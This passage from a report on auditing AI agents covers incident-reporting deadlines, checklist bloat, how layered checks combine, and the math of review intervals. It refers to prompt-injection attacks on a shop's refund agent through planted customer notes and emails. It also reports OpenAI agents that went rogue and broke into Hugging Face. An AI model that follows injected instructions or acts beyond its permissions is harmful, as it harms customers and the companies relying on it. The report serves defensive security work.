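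The shop would have the same problem. If 20 of its 10,000 conversations contained a successful attack, a reader that caught 80% of them would find 16, miss 4 and raise about 500 false alarms. For refunds, the database query from step five is far better. For questions that need a reader, the shop can use a model from a different supplier than its agent's and have a person check a random sample of the transcripts marked clean. If a sample of 60 contains no attacks, probably fewer than 5% of the transcripts marked clean contain one.

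It's also worth testing, before an incident, whether the model chosen to read the logs will do so. Two of the models that Hall and Thompson tried, Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to label the logs, and OpenAI's own cybersecurity filters at first hindered METR's work.

METR took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details. METR also admits to worrying that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in. The inquiry explains what the agents did but didn't cover OpenAI's safeguards or planned repairs, so it provides no independent evidence that the repairs work.

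### Reports that are due before the audit ends

Some companies have to report an incident long before they can explain it. Two state laws set reporting deadlines for frontier developers, companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The shop isn't a frontier developer, but a company that supplies its model may be.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
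| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that one has occurred, or knows enough to reasonably believe so |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority | 24 hours, to a suitable authority |
| Later corrections | Allowed | Allowed |

The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws require the same four details: the date, the reason the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the event involved internal use of the model. The California terms come from the text of the law on Counsel Stack, and the New York terms come from a summary by IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher. A developer doesn't need to know the root cause to report these details, and can usually supply them after the first two steps of the audit.

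In the Hugging Face case, the outside audit was finished weeks after an incident report would have been due. If a developer had discovered such an incident on 13 July, the last day of the attack, New York's reporting deadline would have been 16 July and California's 28 July. METR and OpenAI did not agree on the scope of the outside inquiry until 29 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August. A regulator that waited for a finished audit would lose six weeks in which it could warn other companies.

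Early accounts of an incident are often wrong. Hugging Face published a first notice on 16 July, added a detailed reconstruction on 27 July, and corrected what it had said about outside parties on 30 July (Dubach, *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*). A first report should therefore separate confirmed facts from guesses and leave the cause open. It should also leave out assurances like Cline's statement that all its old keys no longer worked until somebody has tried the keys.

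Many serious incidents don't have to be reported under these laws. Most of the events that must be reported in New York involve death, injury or catastrophic damage, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. California's definition is also narrow. The state said the Hugging Face break-in didn't meet its threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

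An incident below the threshold can still lead to a lawsuit. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the break-in four months later, according to LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026). A company that deleted its logs after the repairs would have little evidence to use in its defense.

### How the checklist grows

Teams add a check after every audited incident, and few remove any. Suppose a team's release checklist has 60 manual items that take 20 minutes each, and the team adds four more a month after incidents and near misses.

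| Hours per release audit | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All new items are manual | 20 | 36 | 52 |
| The team automates three quarters of them | 20 | 24 | 28 |

If the team adds only manual items, the audit passes 40 hours, a full working week for one person, after 15 months. With automation, it takes five years to reach that length. If the team still has only 20 hours for the audit after two years of manual additions, each of its 156 items gets less than eight minutes, and people will start to tick items off without properly checking them.

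The 72 automated checks need maintenance, and each one makes it more likely that a false failure will delay a sound change.

In 2018, the workplace safety researchers Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker named the same problem "safety clutter", meaning safety work that accumulates and persists without making operations safer. The podcast episode *What is safety clutter?* discusses their paper and its three tests for an activity: whether it contributes to safety, how confident people are that it does, and whether they agree. It also covers how clutter arises, for example when two procedures do the same job or a rule meant for one situation is applied to all of them.

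Such rules often follow incidents. AIHS's *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds* (2026) reports on a study by Raheemy, Hallowell, Lingard and Sherratt, who held focus groups with 29 safety professionals and observed work on 11 building sites for about 200 hours. After serious accidents, companies often imposed blanket rules on work that didn't carry the same risk. One participant spent over 90 minutes every morning on overlapping forms. A superintendent complained that "they just add stuff without actually seeing if it works or not."

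The study didn't show that clutter causes injuries. Water Source's *Unlocking increased productivity, cost savings and work satisfaction through safety decluttering* describes a trial with Griffith University in which removing clutter raised productivity, but the trial involved routine, repetitive work at one water utility. A software team can't tell from either result how many security checks it can safely drop. But while nobody can stage a fall from a scaffold to test a safety form, a software team can put an old flaw back into a test copy and see whether a check catches it.

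### Checks that fit only the last incident

A check can pass the test in step seven and still be nearly useless. After the Cline incident, a team could write a check that searches each package for the command that installs OpenClaw. It would flag the altered version and pass the corrected one, but it would miss an intruder who installed something else. Statisticians call it overfitting when a rule matches the case it came from too closely to work on new ones.

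Statisticians usually address this problem by testing the rule on cases its author hasn't seen. At the shop, one developer writes the check while a colleague writes five variants of the attack and keeps them secret. The variants might use another language, another pretext, or a parcel status instead of an email. A filter that looks for messages from banks would miss most of them. The refund-card test would stop any variant that sends money to a card other than the one used for the order, because the test doesn't depend on the text.

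A check can also be too broad. After one bad refund, the director might demand that a person approve every refund. If the shop pays 3,000 refunds a month and each approval takes two minutes, approvals will take 100 hours a month, and the approvers will probably stop reading closely within weeks. The refund-card rule blocks the same attack without affecting ordinary refunds.

An incident also draws attention away from other risks. The shop could spend months testing refund emails while the delivery company's tool collects customers' addresses unnoticed. Learning from other companies' incidents helps to correct this. For example, the public AI Incident Database lists the Cline case with links to five reports, and even a shop that has never published a package can use the check on replaced keys. The shop could reserve at least one of its four monthly additions for a check from another company's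 incident.

### Merging, automating and retiring checks

To remove a check safely, the team has to know why it exists. For each check, the team should record the incident that led to it, who owns it, how many minutes it takes, and the old version that fails it.

| Action | When | What to do first |
|---|---|---|
| Merge two checks | One test can detect both flaws | Run the merged test on both old versions |
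| Automate a check | Its pass condition needs no judgment | Run the script and the manual test side by side for a few releases |
| Narrow a check | It applies to parts of the system without the risk | Write down which parts it still covers |
| Retire a check | The component is gone, or another check covers the same flaw | Put the flaw back in a test copy and see whether another check catches it |

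Automation should start with the items that take the most time. A 20-minute item repeated at every weekly release takes about 17 hours a year, so a script that takes a day to write saves that much time in about six months. A long run of passes does not justify retiring an item.

The shop could apply the last rule to its 300 attack runs before each release. Staff would remove the refund-card rule from a test copy and confirm that the new pull-request test fails. They could then drop the 300 runs from the release checklist, because the attacks remain in the nightly set. If the agent later gains a tool that sends gift cards, the refund-card rule won't cover that tool, so the release audit will need attack runs for it.

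A time limit keeps teams from forgetting these rules. The team in the example would reach a 24-hour cap on its release audit after a year, even if it automated three quarters of the additions. From then on, each new manual item would have to replace an old one, about once a month. The head of security can raise the cap but has to explain why in writing.

People who lived through an incident are often the least willing to drop the check it produced. Outside reviewers aren't attached to these checks, so each quarter the organization can ask them to propose ten to remove, with the test-copy result for each.

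## How the four layers combine and how often each should run

The four layers don't all find the same flaws, so the shop can't keep only the cheapest one. It has to decide how to divide its hours among them and how often to pay for outside reviewers.

### Different methods find different flaws

In *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022) used four techniques on OpenMRS, an open-source medical-records system with almost four million lines of code. They ran static scanners, and they ran dynamic scanners that automatically attack the running system. People also tested the system by hand, running 131 written test cases based on an OWASP standard (systematic testing) and attacking the system in whatever way seemed promising (exploratory testing).

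| Technique | Flaws found | More severe flaws | Found by no other technique | Flaws per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static scanners | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Dynamic scanners | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

Static scanners found 823 flaws, by far the most of any technique, but only 17% of them were among the more severe, compared with 89% for exploratory testing. The other techniques found only one of those 823 flaws. Systematic testing found few flaws, but it was the only technique to find at least one in each of the nine OWASP categories the study covered. Static scanning, exploratory testing and systematic testing correspond roughly to the shop's pull-request scans, quarterly reviews and release checklist, respectively.

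The hourly rates are the weakest part of the study because they come from students who reported their own times on small parts of the system. The researchers estimated that they themselves confirmed 18 to 32 flaws an hour from static scanners, so exploratory testing may not be the most efficient technique for experts. The exploratory total also took 62 students to produce, and 100 of its 165 severe flaws were of one type. But an earlier study of three smaller systems also concluded that each technique finds flaws the others miss.

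Scanners for agents disagree too. *After the Party* (2026) compared three of them on 61,990 skills, which are add-on packages of instructions and scripts for the agent OpenClaw. At least one scanner flagged 24,148 skills, but only 446 were flagged by all three. According to the paper, this disagreement doesn't prove that the scanners complement each other, because scanners with many false alarms also disagree. In a sample that people checked, between a quarter and a half of each scanner's alarms were false.

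Human testers also vary in what they find. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) had ten professionals attack a university network of about 8,000 machines. Together they found 49 flaws. Most of the testers found the same two, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people. On such a large network, some of this variation comes from testers looking in different places.

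### Why multiplying miss rates misleads

Suppose the shop's pull-request checks catch 50% of flaws and one quarterly review catches 60%. If the two layers miss flaws independently, 20% escape both (0.5 × 0.4). But both layers may miss the same hard flaws, in which case more than 20% would escape. In the table, half of all flaws are easy and half are hard.

| | Easy flaws | Hard flaws | All flaws |
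|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by pull-request checks | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Caught by one quarterly review | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Escape both | 1% | 63% | 32% |

The two layers have the same average catch rates as before, but 32% of flaws escape, nearly all of them hard. In general, the share that escapes is the product of the layers' average miss rates plus the covariance of their miss rates, which measures how much the layers tend to miss the same flaws. Here the covariance is 0.12. If the reviewers instead caught 30% of the easy flaws and 90% of the hard ones, their average would still be 60%, but only 8% of flaws would escape.

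Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) prove a general version in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Repeating one method never does better than multiplication predicts, and does worse whenever some flaws are harder to find than others. Combining two different methods can do better or worse than multiplication predicts. They illustrate this with an experiment in which 27 students read the code of two railway-signalling programs, each with eight planted faults, and 36 others tested the programs.

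| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two code readers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One reader and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, by multiplication | 19.4% | 21.7% |

In both programs, one reader and one tester together missed fewer faults than two readers or two testers. In the second program, they missed fewer than multiplying their separate miss rates would predict, because many faults that were hard for one group were easy for the other. Only 15% of readers missed one of these faults, compared with 94% of testers.

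Some flaws in agents escape an entire class of tools. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) tested three ordinary code scanners on 100 skills, half of them vulnerable. The scanners caught 58% to 68% of the vulnerable skills but none of the prompt-injection patterns. The paper's own scanner, which also uses a language model, caught 79% of those patterns. A team that already runs Semgrep would therefore gain little protection against injection by adding Bandit, even if Bandit's overall recall is high.

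### How long a flaw stays live

A flaw's exposure time is how long it is live in production before somebody finds it. Suppose reviewers check the system every *T* days and find any given flaw with probability *q* each time.

1. A flaw that goes live at a random moment waits *T*/2 days on average for the next review.
2. Finding it takes 1/*q* reviews on average, so reviewers miss it 1/*q* − 1 times first. Each miss adds *T* days.
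3. The expected exposure time is *T*/2 + *T*(1/*q* − 1), which simplifies to *T*(1/*q* − 1/2).

Reviews every 90 days that each find 60% of flaws would leave a flaw live for 105 days on average. If each review found every flaw, the average would be 45 days. Raising *q*, the share of flaws found, from 60% to 80% would cut the average to 68 days, about the same as keeping *q* at 60% and reviewing every 58 days.

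The *q* in this formula has to describe the flaws that reach the reviewers. In the example with easy and hard flaws, the pull-request checks let through 10% of the easy ones and 90% of the hard ones, so nine in ten of the flaws that go live are hard. Reviewers find only 36% of this mixture in one visit, rather than 60%. The easy flaws stay live for 55 days on average and the hard ones for 255, so the average across all live flaws is 235 days.

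Even that may be optimistic, since the formula treats each review as independent. A reviewer who missed a flaw in January will probably miss it again in April, which is another reason to rotate reviewers.

### The cheapest interval

Frequent reviews cost more in fees, and infrequent ones let flaws do more harm. Four quantities determine the best compromise:

- *C* is the cost of one review.
- *h* is the average harm that one live flaw causes per day.
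- *λ* (lambda) is the number of new flaws per day that get past the earlier layers.
- *q* is the chance that a review finds a given live flaw.

The average number of live flaws is *λ* times the exposure time, so the total cost per day is *C*/*T* + *hλT*(1/*q* − 1/2). This is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives the cheapest interval:

*T*\* = √(*C* / (*hλ*(1/*q* − 1/2)))

In this invented example, a review costs $40,000 ($30,000 in fees and $10,000 of the shop's own time), each live flaw does $300 of harm a day, one flaw escapes every 30 days, and *q* is 0.6. The cheapest interval between reviews is then about 59 days, or 41 days if flaws escape twice as often.

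| Days between reviews | Review cost per day | Harm per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | $1,333 | $350 | $1,683 |
| 59 | $678 | $688 | $1,366 |
| 90 | $444 | $1,050 | $1,494 |
| 365 | $110 | $4,258 | $4,368 |

With these inputs, a quarterly review costs only 9% more than the optimum, so the shop can keep that convenient schedule. A yearly review costs more than three times as much. If nine in ten escaped flaws are hard, as in the earlier example, the cheapest interval falls to 39 days and a quarterly review costs 37% more than the optimum.

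The shop can get *C* from its invoices and payroll. For *λ*, it can count the flaws that got past the earlier layers and date each one by the change that introduced it, though this misses flaws nobody has found. It can estimate *q* by putting old flaws back into the version the reviewers test, or more roughly from the overlap between two reviewers' findings. The hardest input to estimate is *h*, but the square root reduces the effect of errors, so an estimate four times too high only halves the interval.

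The formula also assumes that two live flaws do twice the harm of one. *Further Approximate Optimum Inspection Intervals* (Leung, 2005) studies the opposite case, a machine that stops completely at its first failure. A similar square-root formula works well there when inspections are cheap. But in an example where each inspection costs $90,000, it gives about 138 days, while the true optimum is about 467, because a machine that has already stopped loses nothing more from a second failure. Likewise, if one open route to free refunds already attracts every thief, a second adds little harm, and the shop's best interval is longer than the formula suggests.

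He, Maillart and Prokopyev (2015) add maintenance at fixed times, whether or not an inspection has found a failure. The shop could similarly replace its refund key and rebuild its customer notes from verified records twice a year. That would disable a stolen key or remove a planted note that every reviewer had missed.

**The formula doesn't account for rare catastrophes.** An average harm of $300 a day could come from small bad refunds every day or from a one-in-10,000 daily chance of losing $3 million. The formula gives the same interval for both, but only the second could bankrupt the shop. The shop also can't measure such a small chance. By the 3/*n* rule, it would need 30,000 days, or 82 years, with one live flaw and no catastrophe to show that the daily chance is below one in 10,000. It should instead limit the possible loss, for example by having the payment provider cap total refunds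 at $10,000 a day.

### Cheaper audits and faster attackers

AI has lowered the price of some audits. Lin and colleagues also ran AI agents on the university network. Some versions cost $18 an hour, compared with $60 for a professional. The best agent beat nine of the ten people, although 18% of its findings were false. The agents used 2025 models, so current ones probably do better.

Two other studies used the same deliberately vulnerable practice network. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?* (2026), a full automated test cost about $28.50 and gained control of four of the five machines. In *Autonomous Active Directory Exploitation via Multi-Model Harness Orchestration* (2026), each confirmed finding cost about $3 with the best setup. By the paper's rough estimate, a junior human tester would cost 10 to 21 times as much for the same coverage. A real system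 has fewer flaws to find, and somebody has to check the findings.

Suppose an automated audit of the shop's agent costs $400, mostly for a person's time, and finds only 30% of live flaws. With the other inputs unchanged, the cheapest interval is about four days. Low recall shortens the interval because flaws go undetected through more audits, but auditing more often doesn't help with flaws that the tool can never find.

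It is harder to say whether the outside reviewers can then come less often. If automated audits remove half of the flaws that would otherwise have remained until the outside review, the interval between reviews grows from 59 to 83 days. But the remaining flaws will be harder to find, and if the reviewers find only 40% of them, the interval shrinks back to 63 days. So although cheap automation is a good reason to add a weekly audit, it does little to justify cutting the quarterly one.

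Attackers have cheap tools too. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used familiar weaknesses but found them faster. Attackers can now find a forgotten key in minutes that might once have gone unnoticed for years. A week later, after two AI models solved the hardest hacking exercise built by the UK's AI Security Institute, the NCSC advised organizations to patch within hours (KBY Technologies, 2026, *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*).

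In the formula, faster attackers raise *h*, the harm per day. If *h* doubles, the cheapest interval between reviews falls from 59 days to 41, and if it quadruples, to 29. But once attackers are fast enough, more frequent reviews barely help. The table shows the chance that attackers find a new flaw before the next review, assuming they are equally likely to find it on any day.

| Average time attackers need | Review every 90 days | Review every 30 days |
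|---|---|---|
| One year | 11% | 4% |
| One day | 99% | 97% |

Monthly reviews cost three times as much and prevent nearly two thirds of these early discoveries if attackers are slow, but almost none if they are fast. Against fast attackers, the shop would do better to spend the extra money on checks before release and on strict limits for its tools. Monitoring also becomes more useful, since the NCSC describes the current attack tools as noisy and easy to detect.

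### The shop's four flaws in each layer

| Flaw | Pull request | Release | Quarter | Incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe order lookup | A scanner blocks it in minutes, unless it is already in the baseline | Malformed order numbers reveal it | Reviewers would probably find it | The database log shows whose records leaked |
| Refund key without a limit | The code doesn't show the key's permissions | The $201 request reveals it | Reviewers check that staff tested the right key | One large refund reveals it |
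| Path through the customer notes | Stored attacks cover only known wordings | Drawing the paths can reveal it, but 300 attack runs missed it | Reviewers have time to connect the steps, but can still miss it | The inquiry adds the refund-card test, which blocks later attempts |
| Tracking tool that changes later | A changed hash withholds the tool and opens a pull request | Nothing is wrong yet, so staff can only test the hash check | Reviewers may find it months late | Customers may never notice, so no inquiry starts |

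Without the pull-request layer, the unsafe lookup reaches the release audit along with every other ordinary flaw, and staff run out of time for the difficult ones. If the hash check is missing too, the tracking tool can collect addresses until a quarterly reviewer notices. If each review has a 60% chance of catching it, that takes 105 days on average.

Without the release layer, nobody tests the refund key until the outside reviewers arrive. The shop also loses its only routine check that the live settings match the tested ones.

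Without the quarterly layer, the tests cover only attacks the staff already know about, so the path through the notes will probably stay open until an attacker finds it.

**Without the incident layer**, the shop saves nothing in a year with no incidents. After an attack, it might refund the customer and delete the false note but leave the refund tool unchanged, so a later email with a new pretext would work too.

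If money is short, the release checklist is probably the best place to save. Systematic testing of OpenMRS found only 11 flaws that all other techniques missed. The shop should shorten the list but keep the items on money, private data and permissions stored outside the code.

### Three schedules

The hours below are rough estimates of human work in an ordinary year, excluding repairs and initial setup. Setup can take considerable time. For example, Elder and colleagues spent more than 20 hours on each of three scanners to apply them thoroughly to OpenMRS.

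| Hours per year | Small open-source agent | Company agent that moves money | Frontier developer's coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull request | Half an hour a week on warnings: 26 | Three hours a week on warnings and tests: 156 | Four full-time staff, and 2,000 warnings at 15 minutes: 7,700 |
| Release | 12 short checklists at 2 hours: 24 | 12 full checklists at 15 hours, and 40 short ones at 2: 260 | 24 full checklists at 120 hours, and 250 daily checks at 1: 3,130 |
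| Quarter | 4 automated audits at 2 hours, and one 16-hour review a year: 24 | 4 outside reviews at 180 hours, and 52 automated audits at 1: 772 | 4 outside reviews at 1,920 hours: 7,680 |
| Incident | One inquiry at 16 hours, and 10 hours reading security reports: 26 | 2 inquiries at 60 hours, and 10 near misses at 4: 160 | 12 inquiries at 200 hours, and 100 near misses at 10: 3,400 |
| Total | 100 | 1,348 | 21,910 |

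**The small open-source agent** has two volunteers and no audit budget. They use free scanners, which block only on narrow rules so that false alarms don't take up their time. Their short release checklist covers the keys for publishing new versions, the commands the agent can run, and a comparison of the published package with the source code. Once a year, they swap reviews with the maintainers of another project.

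The main loss is regular outside review, so weaknesses that take several steps to exploit can stay open for a year or more. To limit the damage, the agent should ask for approval before it runs commands or sends data anywhere. The ten hours for reading security reports may be the most valuable in the schedule, given what happened when Cline left one unanswered for 39 days.

**The company agent** is the shop's agent. Auditing it takes 1,348 hours a year, about three quarters of a full-time job, and outside reviewers work 640 of those hours. The shop runs the full checklist on releases that contain a material change, about once a month, and a short checklist on the others. It keeps the outside review quarterly because that interval is close to the optimum under the invented inputs. It should move the next review earlier if escaped flaws become more frequent, or if it plans to raise the refund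 limit, so that the review comes before the increase.

**The frontier developer's coding agent** runs commands on a very large number of computers, so a single flaw can harm many people at once and attackers have a strong incentive to look for one. The developer releases daily and needs about twelve full-time people for security audits. They spend about half of their hours on checks before release, because a fast attacker could exploit a flaw before the next review. The developer runs the full checklist whenever the model, the harness or the permissions change.

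Two outside firms each send four people for six weeks a quarter, one after the other, so outsiders are testing the agent almost all year. Without them, the developer would depend on its own staff and models for new attack ideas, and its staff and models may share the same blind spots.
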